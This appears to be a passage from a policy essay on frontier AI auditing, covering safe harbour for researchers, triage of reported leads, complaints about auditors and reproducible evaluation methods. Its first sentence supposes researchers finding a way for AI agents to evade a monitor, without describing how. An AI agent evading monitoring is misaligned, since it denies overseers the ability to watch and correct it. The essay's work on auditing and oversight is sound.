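A university group that finds a way for agents to evade a monitor could ask an embedded evaluator to check whether a company's agents have used that method. The researchers would need to be able to contact the evaluator without risking a lawsuit or a suspended account. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a safe harbour only for people who follow established good practice, which would meet part of this need.

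The paper attaches that condition to avoid a "liability gap", in which people escape responsibility for harm they have caused. Someone would also have to sort useful leads from weak ones, and six METR staff at Anthropic can't read hundreds of reports a week. The reporting site that Longpre and colleagues helped build could do some of the sorting. Confidentiality rules might also stop the evaluator from telling the researchers what she found. They would then get little in return for their lead and might prefer to publish it straight away. She could at least publish how many leads she had received and how many she had followed up.

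People could use a similar channel to make complaints about the evaluators themselves. A 2025 version of California's AB 1405 would have let people report misconduct by AI auditors and had the state share those reports with other agencies for enforcement, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

#### Publish methods that others can repeat

*Frontier AI Auditing* calls for audit procedures to be transparent and reproducible wherever feasible. The AI Evaluator Forum letter also asks evaluators to publish their methods and companies to let them explain where they disagree with one another. Repeating a test can show how much its result depended on chance or on the wording of a question. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations don't measure how much a model's answers vary.

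Evaluators would have to spend time writing instructions that outsiders could follow, which would leave less time for finding problems. An evaluator can publish how she writes and grades her questions but keep the questions themselves secret, so that companies can't train their models on them. Outsiders could then write similar questions and try them on public models, though checking a finding based on a company's private logs would still require a second team inside the company.
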